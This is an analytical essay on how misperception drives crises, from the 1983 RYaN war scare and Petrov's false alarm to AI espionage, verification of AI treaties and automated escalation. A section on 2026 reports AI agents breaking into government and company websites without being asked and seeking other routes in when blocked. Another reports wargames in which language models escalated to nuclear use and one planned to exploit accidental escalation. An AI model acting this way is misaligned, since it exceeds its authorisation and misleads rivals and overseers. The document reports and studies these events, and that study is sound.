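In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a programme called RYaN to detect American intentions, with help from East Germany's Stasi and other allied services. The name comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, contains 233 pages of translated Stasi files on the programme. The KGB planned to look for troop movements and nuclear maintenance, but also for full car parks near government offices, large blood drives, closed museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. According to Unredacted (2014), the KGB received funding for 300 new posts to do this work.

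*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the programme also had a computer model containing 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power by 1984. Its purpose, according to a declassified American report quoted by Business Insider, was to find situations in which Soviet decline "might tempt a US first strike". The designers had therefore assumed that American intentions followed from the balance of power. Even if the 45 per cent estimate was fair, it did not show that President Reagan wanted a nuclear war.

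In early November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It concluded a larger series of exercises that had included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Some aircrews practised with realistic dummy warheads. According to Jones and colleagues, the Soviet response included more than 36 intelligence flights, the movement of nuclear weapons to combat units by helicopter, and a week-long halt to all other flying.

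Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, described the alert in a 1989 memo, which the State Department reproduced in an *Editorial Note* to its published records. Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in every regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order covered the whole force. Perroots knew only part of this at the time. He told his commander that the evidence did not justify raising the American alert in return, and the Soviet aircraft soon stood down. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known the rest.

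American officials disagreed about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack. In two estimates in 1984, intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their talk of one was propaganda, noting that only selected air units had gone on alert. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, called those estimates overconfident. It considered three explanations for Soviet behaviour: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and genuine fear of an American first strike. The board thought the fear was probably real, and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

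The secrecy of the alert counts against propaganda as a full explanation. Soviet commanders halted their flights without announcing it, and American intelligence took about a week to notice. The board also complained that the 1984 analysts had never specified what precautions the Soviet Union would take if it really feared attack. In terms of Bayes' rule, they had rejected that explanation without estimating how likely a limited alert would be if it were true, so they had no good way to judge what the alert meant.

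Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Miles makes the fullest sceptical case in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. He found no sign that Soviet leaders considered a preemptive strike or thought that Able Archer concealed a real one. He argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that its staff did not settle their list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about the programme had not yet been made. Most claims of a near war go back to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. Miles also notes that senior Soviet officials did not mention the exercise in their memoirs.

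These are good reasons to doubt that RYaN nearly started a war. They explain the air alert less well, because the evidence for it came from American intelligence and Gordievsky did not know about it. But the alert does not prove that anyone planned to strike first, since a state guarding against a surprise attack would also arm some aircraft. The evidence best fits a military that took serious precautions under leaders who did not expect an immediate attack. This conclusion could change, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed.

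Soviet leaders may have feared falling behind militarily more than an imminent attack. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, judged that they were not very nervous about an immediate clash but were "very nervous" about the military balance in five to ten years. Miles likewise found that Warsaw Pact defence ministers, meeting in late 1983, were preoccupied with the West's growing superiority, not with a surprise attack. Such worries are more a motive for preventive war than for preemption.

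### Kreps's case for better AI

Kreps thinks that more capable AI could reduce these errors. She is writing about AGI, which leaders could use to forecast how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or how the rival might interpret a military manoeuvre. She expects AGI to be 15 to 30 years away and considers the uncertain period before it arrives the most dangerous, so a fast and visible transition might be safer than a slow and secretive one.

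Kreps proposes that governments and companies run their own simulations but agree on how to test them and present the results, rather than share a single system run by the United Nations. If rivals received roughly similar forecasts, they would have a common starting point for diplomacy. Kreps would welcome that similarity in a crisis, although critics often complain that AI makes everyone's work alike.

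Such forecasts could help with the submarine example if both sides had good data on how often the submarines dispersed in peacetime. But a better forecasting system cannot replace records that the rival keeps secret. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to see one another's test results and computing use, and much of her case depends on that assumption. RYaN was also a computer system meant to prevent a surprise, but more computing power would not have corrected its designers' belief that a weaker Soviet Union invited attack.

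Kreps acknowledges that leaders might treat a system's forecasts as neutral truth, and that small errors could build up over a chain of decisions. She wants armed forces to test the systems early and to keep procedures for known faults, as they do for aircraft. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objects to the speed itself, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. Pruet and colleagues warn that a government that understands its rival better may also become more confident that it can win.

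The hardest part may be getting states to disclose enough. Kreps accepts that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive, and she suggests that China might see secrecy as a way to gain a lead. She would therefore begin with small steps that each side can verify, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware.

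## Secrecy, espionage and sabotage between rivals

Countries that compete over military AI have good reasons to disclose little. Software is easy to copy, so a published technique soon stops being an advantage. Rivals can also exploit any weakness a country reveals. Secrecy protects the side that is behind, because a rival that knew the size of its lead might exploit it. But when both sides hide their work, each has to rely on spies to check on the other. A state that catches those spies will usually guard its secrets more closely, which gives its rival more reason to spy.

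States do not keep all of their military AI capabilities secret. A government that wants to deter an attack has to show some of its strength, and American companies openly sell models much like the ones the US military uses.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

Most AI secrets sit on computer networks, so spying on a rival's AI usually means breaking into its systems. Buchanan (2017) argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that such intrusions create a security dilemma, in which two states that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often think it prudent to hack each other.

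His argument starts with how states prepare cyberattacks. An army can build a missile at home and choose the target later, but code meant to disable a particular network has to fit that network. The attacker must therefore break in well ahead of time, study the network and perhaps test its code on a replica. Even a state that only wants the option of retaliating has to break in during peacetime.

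A state that only wants to defend itself also has a reason to break into its rivals' networks, because hacking tools are much easier to stop once the defender has seen them. The United States hacked Chinese hackers in the 2000s to learn who they were and how they worked, Buchanan said in an interview with Sebenius (2017). Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the National Security Agency (NSA) entered the computers from which Chinese operators launched their intrusions and found their tools, past victims and future targets.

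The victim of a network intrusion cannot easily tell whether the intruder is defending itself or preparing to attack, because a defensive intruder also has the access it would need to do damage. According to Buchanan, the attacks that wiped computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco required no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

An intelligence agency might break into the laboratory that writes software for a rival's drones to find out whether the drones can attack as a group. The account it uses to read the code may also let it change the code or corrupt the training data. If the laboratory's staff discover the intrusion, they may see which files the intruder copied, but a saboteur would also begin by copying files. If a spy and a saboteur are equally likely to leave the same traces, the staff cannot use those traces to tell which one broke in.

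The victim then has to judge the intrusion by what it already believed. Buchanan expects that judgement to depend on how far it trusts the intruder, how important the network is and how dangerous it thinks intrusions are in general. A government that decides an attack is close might escalate or try to strike first. If states openly threatened to sabotage each other's AI, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, it would be more plausible that an intrusion meant an attack was close.

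Buchanan's last step, from a discovered intrusion to a first strike, has the least evidence. In February 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt those services in a future conflict. China denied it. The United States had reached the conclusion Buchanan feared, but it responded by removing the hackers and publishing their methods. No state is publicly known to have gone to war because it mistook an intrusion for the start of an attack. But Washington thought China was saving the sabotage for a later conflict, and the same discovery during a crisis over Taiwan could seem far more urgent.

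### What is known about covert activity over AI

Most of the publicly known covert activity over AI concerns commercial secrets and chips. The clearest case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them, while secretly working with technology companies in China. To convict him of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body acting for it, but it did not have to decide whether a Chinese agency had directed him.

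Courts have also confirmed some chip smuggling. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and in 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to evading those rules. Prosecutors said he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

The larger figures are still allegations. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. According to the indictment, the defendants used thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors. Epoch AI also cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion in AI chips between April and July 2025. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than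 it imported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Even if these figures are right, they do not show how many chips reached a military laboratory.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training its own model on that model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS (2026) warns that distillation bypasses the security American companies have built around their models, and that once one Chinese developer has gained abilities this way, others can distil them from its model. This American account concerns the actions of private companies and does not establish that the Chinese government was involved.

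Governments and companies have also accused foreign states of hacking. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. The United States has not confirmed this. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. China denies sponsoring such attacks.

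These cases support the claim that competition over AI encourages spying, although both countries spied on each other's technology long before that competition began. The claim about sabotage has much less support, because no public evidence shows that the United States or China has sabotaged the other's AI programme.

### Why inspections are hard to agree

Rivals could avoid some of this spying by letting each other's inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they seldom do. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by attacking. Sometimes no inspection can do both, so two governments can't make a deal even when both would benefit from it.

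In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. If future rewards count about as much as present ones, the first state will keep its promise when:

(q + d(1 − q)) × S ≥ q × G − k

q is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and the cheating state stands to lose this value. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapon than under the punishment for cheating, and k is the cost of the attempt.

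Suppose q is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 40 to the cheat (G = 40), the deal holds as long as the watching state would detect at least about 22 per cent of attempts. If the weapon is worth 80, the watching state would have to detect at least 67 per cent. States that expect AI to be decisive therefore need to watch each other very closely.

Two rival states with an arms control deal do not need inspections if their spies and satellites can detect significant cheating. Otherwise, the state under suspicion has to open its sites, and what inspectors learn there may help the inspecting state to fight. If that makes war or a renewed arms race look better to the inspecting state than the deal, it will break the deal.

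Coe and Vaynman show that, without this danger, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could watch each other more closely. But monitoring in their model can miss cheating and never raises a false alarm, so the model leaves out wars that begin with a false alarm.

A state may have good reasons to keep inspectors out even when it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Because of this obstruction, the inspections never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war.

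### Data centres, chips and model weights

According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict between transparency and security is worst when a capability is small, resembles civilian products or shares a site with other secrets. Large data centres are at least visible. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places them between two examples from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023): missile silos, which are easy to see and recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

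Inspectors checking whether a data centre had trained a forbidden model might ask how many chips it had, how they were connected and how busy they were. Daley points out that the answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work. An air force could use the same information to choose targets.

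Chips that report on their own use might reduce the need for inspectors' visits, but the reports can also leak secrets. A series of reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are. The reporting state also has to consider that its rival might store the reports and learn more from them later with better AI.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are harder still to inspect, because anyone who copies them has the model, whereas an inspector can examine a missile without acquiring it. Inspectors would therefore need to check a model without seeing its weights. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, describes it as feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Such a proof could show that a state was using the model it had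 declared, but not what the model could do.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Nuclear inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons the missiles gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Experts have no comparable measurement that would show in advance whether an AI system is dangerous.

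### Could a state hide a large AI project?

Research on this question mostly concerns the large computing sites used to train the most capable models. Researchers often measure the capacity of these sites in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tries to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts. Its building might cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment that most buildings that small don't have. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One computer program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

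Electricity use can also reveal a site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Drawing that much from a public grid would be hard to hide, but they note that reactors like those on aircraft carriers might supply it covertly.

Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on what a state could hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That limit is not very reassuring, since a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 each.

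People may be harder to hide than chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) lists researchers, operators, ventilation technicians and hardware sellers among those who would know about a data centre. If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, a project with 1,000 people has a 63 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 100 people has about a 10 per cent chance. Scher and colleagues assume widespread concern about the risks of AI, so they expect whistleblowers to come forward. Staff who believe their work protects their country may be less willing to talk.

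Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Baker and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites with strong security. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, a leading 2024 model, on 16,384 H100s, which is within that range.

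*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a data center on the seabed. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it finds that power and cooling would be manageable but repair would be the obstacle. A Meta cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many common faults need a technician on the spot. Heat sensors would probably miss a working underwater site, but analysts could use satellites to monitor the shipyards that build the capsules, and could track the few dozen ships able to lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues therefore consider a site underground, or one disguised as a factory, more likely.

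These estimates come from public information, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. However, the estimates concern the training of very large models, while much military AI needs far less computing power. An army could use a small cluster to adapt an existing model for targeting, and no satellite would distinguish that cluster from ordinary office equipment. Rivals therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a very large secret project, such as an attempt to build AGI, but little chance of finding most secret military software from outside.

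### The test-ban comparison

Governments decide how much undetected activity to tolerate partly on political grounds. Daley gives the example of the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable doubt rather than findings from seismology. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

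Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance. The agreement would only reduce surprise, without limiting AI. Each side would still restrict what inspectors saw for fear of espionage, which would leave doubts about compliance. Opponents at home could use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of espionage. Better AI could speed up this cycle because it would help inspectors both detect cheating and extract more secrets from the same data.

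Opponents of the nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of evasion was unacceptable. Underwater data centres could support the same argument in a debate over AI, since Teague and colleagues consider them unlikely but not impossible.

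Daley wants to slow the cycle with monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what inspectors have collected. He also wants the two sides to test such systems together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, a pace that would be too slow for AI. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, agrees that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expects the same for AI.

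Daley's proposal works only if both governments want to avoid surprise. Nuclear rivals could accept rough equality, but a country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn anyone. Monitoring training runs can also miss new abilities, because a model can gain them from more time to reason, without further training. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model, they are too late to give warning.

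### Can spying calm rivals?

Spying can reassure as well as alarm. If each side's spies find no sign of a secret breakthrough, both can stop preparing for one. American satellites, for example, corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Coe and Vaynman found that the most successful arms limits between the world wars covered large warships, because states could check compliance by espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without inspections.

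The better a search is, the more it should reassure a government when it finds nothing. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden project. If its spies would find such a project 70 per cent of the time and they find nothing, its estimate should fall to about 7 per cent. If they would find it only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent. A search for a huge data centre may resemble the first case, but a search for a new targeting program is probably closer to the second.

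Governments can also remain suspicious when they find no evidence of a weapons program, because they assume the rival is hiding it. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies based this conclusion almost entirely on presumption, and Iraq's skill at concealment seemed to explain the lack of direct evidence.

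Whether spying calms rivals also depends on the method. A satellite can photograph a shipyard but cannot damage it, whereas a hacker inside a laboratory's network may be able to both spy on the laboratory and sabotage it. The warship and missile cases are therefore good evidence that watching from a distance can calm rivals, but weak evidence that hacking can. Satellites can show that a rival has built a data centre, but the rival's code and test results are on the networks that Buchanan worries about.

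Successful spying might also reveal that the rival really has made a breakthrough, which could lead a government to consider a preventive attack.

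## How AI systems can send false signals

Automated systems can produce alarming events that no government intended, unlike a submarine deployment, which is deliberate even if a rival misjudges the reason for it. A warning system can report missiles that do not exist. Two automated defences can trigger each other before an officer on either side has time to intervene. A system can also do something its operators never ordered, and the victim can mistake it for an attack by a state.

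### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov handled the alert at a command centre outside Moscow. The computer gave it the highest level of confidence, and the rules required him to report it up the chain of command at once. Petrov instead told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles.

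Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. Ground radar had also detected nothing. Nazir and Imtiaz think a Soviet retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if he had passed on the alert. That is hard to establish, since his superiors could also have checked the radar and noticed how few missiles were reported.

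By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, and so on the political climate. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a quiet night is one in 100,000, an alarm should raise it to only about 1 per cent. If a severe crisis has already raised the chance to one in 100, the same alarm should raise it to 91 per cent. Officers could therefore reasonably believe a false alarm in a crisis that they would have correctly dismissed in a calm year.

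AI could make such errors harder to catch. Petrov knew how the satellites worked and how they might fail. Nazir and Imtiaz contrast him with an official who receives a 94 per cent launch probability from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. Officials may also have less time to check a warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying a nuclear attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic weapons that steer around sensors, partly with the help of AI, could cut that window to less than ten minutes.

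Nazir and Imtiaz favour warning systems that slow down when they receive strange data, which would build in the caution that Petrov showed. But a real attack might also look strange, and a government that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike will be reluctant to wait.

A machine can also send a false signal by hitting the wrong target. An Indian officer claimed 94 per cent accuracy for an AI targeting system that India used against Pakistan in May 2025. If that means each strike has a 6 per cent chance of error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 strikes is 71 per cent. Most mistakes would not change the course of a war, but some missile launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and Pakistan could take the accidental destruction of one as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

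A failure in a state's own AI can also look like enemy action. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) points out that complex military AI will sometimes fail, and that its users may struggle to tell a failure from foreign interference. A commander whose surveillance network stops working might conclude that the enemy has disabled it to prepare for an attack.

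A government that mistakes an error for a deliberate attack does not always hit back. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew, in the middle of a skirmish, reported that it was diving towards them. Iran's leaders believed the attack was deliberate, but within weeks they accepted a ceasefire in their war with Iraq. Some historians think they did so partly because they expected the United States to join the war against them.

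### Machines reacting to machines

In 2011 two booksellers let software set the price of a biology book on Amazon. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the higher price passed $23 million before a seller stepped in.

Neither bookseller's program was designed to reach an absurd price. Each set its price by multiplying the other's, and the price kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than one, much as in Richardson's model of an arms race. A reaction that grows by 27 per cent a round is about a thousand times stronger after 29 rounds. That would take a month for the booksellers' programs, which updated roughly once a day, but only half a minute for two programs that reacted every second.

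Military writers call the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash a "flash war". Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined one in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange and nobody can fully explain afterwards what caused it. In their story neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, so machines speed up the crisis but people still give the order.

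The booksellers' programs had no upper limit, but commanders can limit what a weapon may do on its own. If a patrol boat's software can return fire but cannot call in aircraft, an exchange of fire between two such boats cannot escalate further unless a person decides it should. The danger is greatest where limits would defeat the system's purpose. According to an analysis from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, software defending a network against automated attack has to act faster than people can. A ship's missile defences also act fast, but they mostly shoot at things already flying towards the ship, and officers can supervise them. An automated counterattack through a network, of the kind Taddeo and Floridi worried about, could do serious damage on the other side.

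A government might also hand control to a machine to show that it will not back down. Horowitz imagined that the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 had carried weapons that would fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* explains that this could have deterred the Soviet Union by forcing it to choose between retreat and war. But Soviet leaders might have thought the Americans were bluffing, and the weapons might have fired by accident. An apology for such an accident would have been hard to believe, since the United States would have spent days insisting that its weapons fired only at ships that crossed the line.

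### The intrusions of 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In 2026, agents from several companies tried to get into computer systems without authorisation, and some succeeded. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health website in June and the AI company Hugging Face in July.

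In September OpenAI disclosed that, during training and testing, its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on the websites of two US government agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and the Census Bureau. Researchers at Transluce, a company that evaluates AI, found that an agent apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. Former officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions like these, according to *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

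Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that the agents on the American sites were often trying to answer ordinary research questions, and that some looked for other ways in when the normal route failed. Nobody had asked the agents to attack anything. OpenAI calls such behaviour misalignment, meaning that it departs from what the developer intended or authorised.

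Governments have said more about damage than about intent. The Education Department found no effect on its website or databases, the SEC knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said that the data involved was public. None of these statements described a hostile act by a state. The clearest comment on intent came from Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a House working group on AI. He said that the agents had no bad intentions, according to Perspectives Med's *Contrôle de l’IA*.

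OpenAI did not notify the Australian government of the June intrusion until 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language report that relays Associated Press reporting. Transluce also found activity on other American government sites that it could not clearly trace to OpenAI.

The only government victims known so far are the developer's own government and a close ally, and both had little reason to suspect an American attack. A Chinese ministry that found an American company's AI agent in its network during a crisis over Taiwan would be far more suspicious, and could not wait three months for the company to explain. Like the victim Buchanan describes, the ministry would have to decide whether the intruder was there to spy or to sabotage, but it would also have to consider the possibility that nobody had sent it.

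Governments face crude hacking attempts all the time, so one more failed attempt on a public website would probably alarm nobody. An AI agent would have to reach something much more sensitive, such as a power grid or a military network, before the targeted government considered war.

### How officials read an attack by a machine

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested what people with government experience might do in that case. They ran the same exercise four times at RAND with 50 participants in all, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and most of the rest were analysts. Each group played senior advisers to the president after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants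 learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it.

Before the participants knew the cause, they disagreed about what to do, because the response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond forcefully enough to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw these responses as incompatible. They also favoured more aggressive action because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow.

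This is the best evidence that a machine's act could lead officials towards war with a state that had done nothing. Acting on a wrong guess could also make it seem correct. If the United States mobilised around Taiwan, China would probably mobilise too, and American officials could think that confirmed their suspicion.

But the participants wanted better ways to trace an attack before choosing a response, and a back channel to China for incidents involving rogue AI. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military networks and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants blamed China, and their hypothetical attack was far more destructive than anything an AI agent has done so far.

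### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to explore how automation might change a crisis between countries. Players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future conflict in East Asia, where all sides had many AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves.

The game opened with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched, then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese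 port on the advice of its AI. The American players could not see the point of the move, and the blockade failed.

China next tried to stop Japanese civilian ships from leaving port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt Chinese submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory, although the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

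RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa account gives at least as much weight to misunderstanding. The American players did not understand what the one-ship blockade meant, and attacks on uncrewed craft may have seemed low-risk to the Chinese players. The allies sank the submarine deliberately, after deciding that China's behaviour was unacceptable, so slower machines might not have prevented the sinking.

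RAND also compared how the two sides used their machines. China let AI make many decisions but still had crews in its vessels, so people died from risks that AI had helped decide to take. The United States and Japan kept people in charge and exposed more machines to danger. RAND considered this arrangement less likely to lead to escalation, but it also left the two countries reacting to China's moves.

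### Language models in simulated crises

Later researchers replaced the human players with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, each copy of a model governed a different invented country. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. These models are now obsolete, but later work followed the study's example.

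In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intended action of its own, and then privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

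At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one model made a nuclear threat or strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in every game with a time limit.

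Payne also built false signals into the games. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and notified only that model, so the opponent saw nothing to mark the action as an accident. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the models sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that this impression would help it keep the territory it had gained.

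Two of the three all-out attacks were accidents, in which the program raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. Both came on the last turn of a game, so Payne's results cannot show how the opponent would have responded.

Several of the worst misjudgements in these games came from underestimating a threat, not from false alarms. After GPT-5.2 had held back for many turns, its opponents predicted that it would continue to do so, and they lost when it escalated near the deadline. They resembled the complacent government in Jervis's deterrence model more than the frightened one in his spiral model.

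Some of Payne's results also reflect how he set up the games. In every game about a shift in power between the two rivals, he found reasoning about acting before an opportunity closed. But Claude's reasoning shows it was told in the instructions that the opportunity might not come again. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the scenarios themselves.

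Models look less warlike when they only give advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put questions from 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises that could escalate, the most cautious model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, and the least cautious did so in 23 per cent. Most of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

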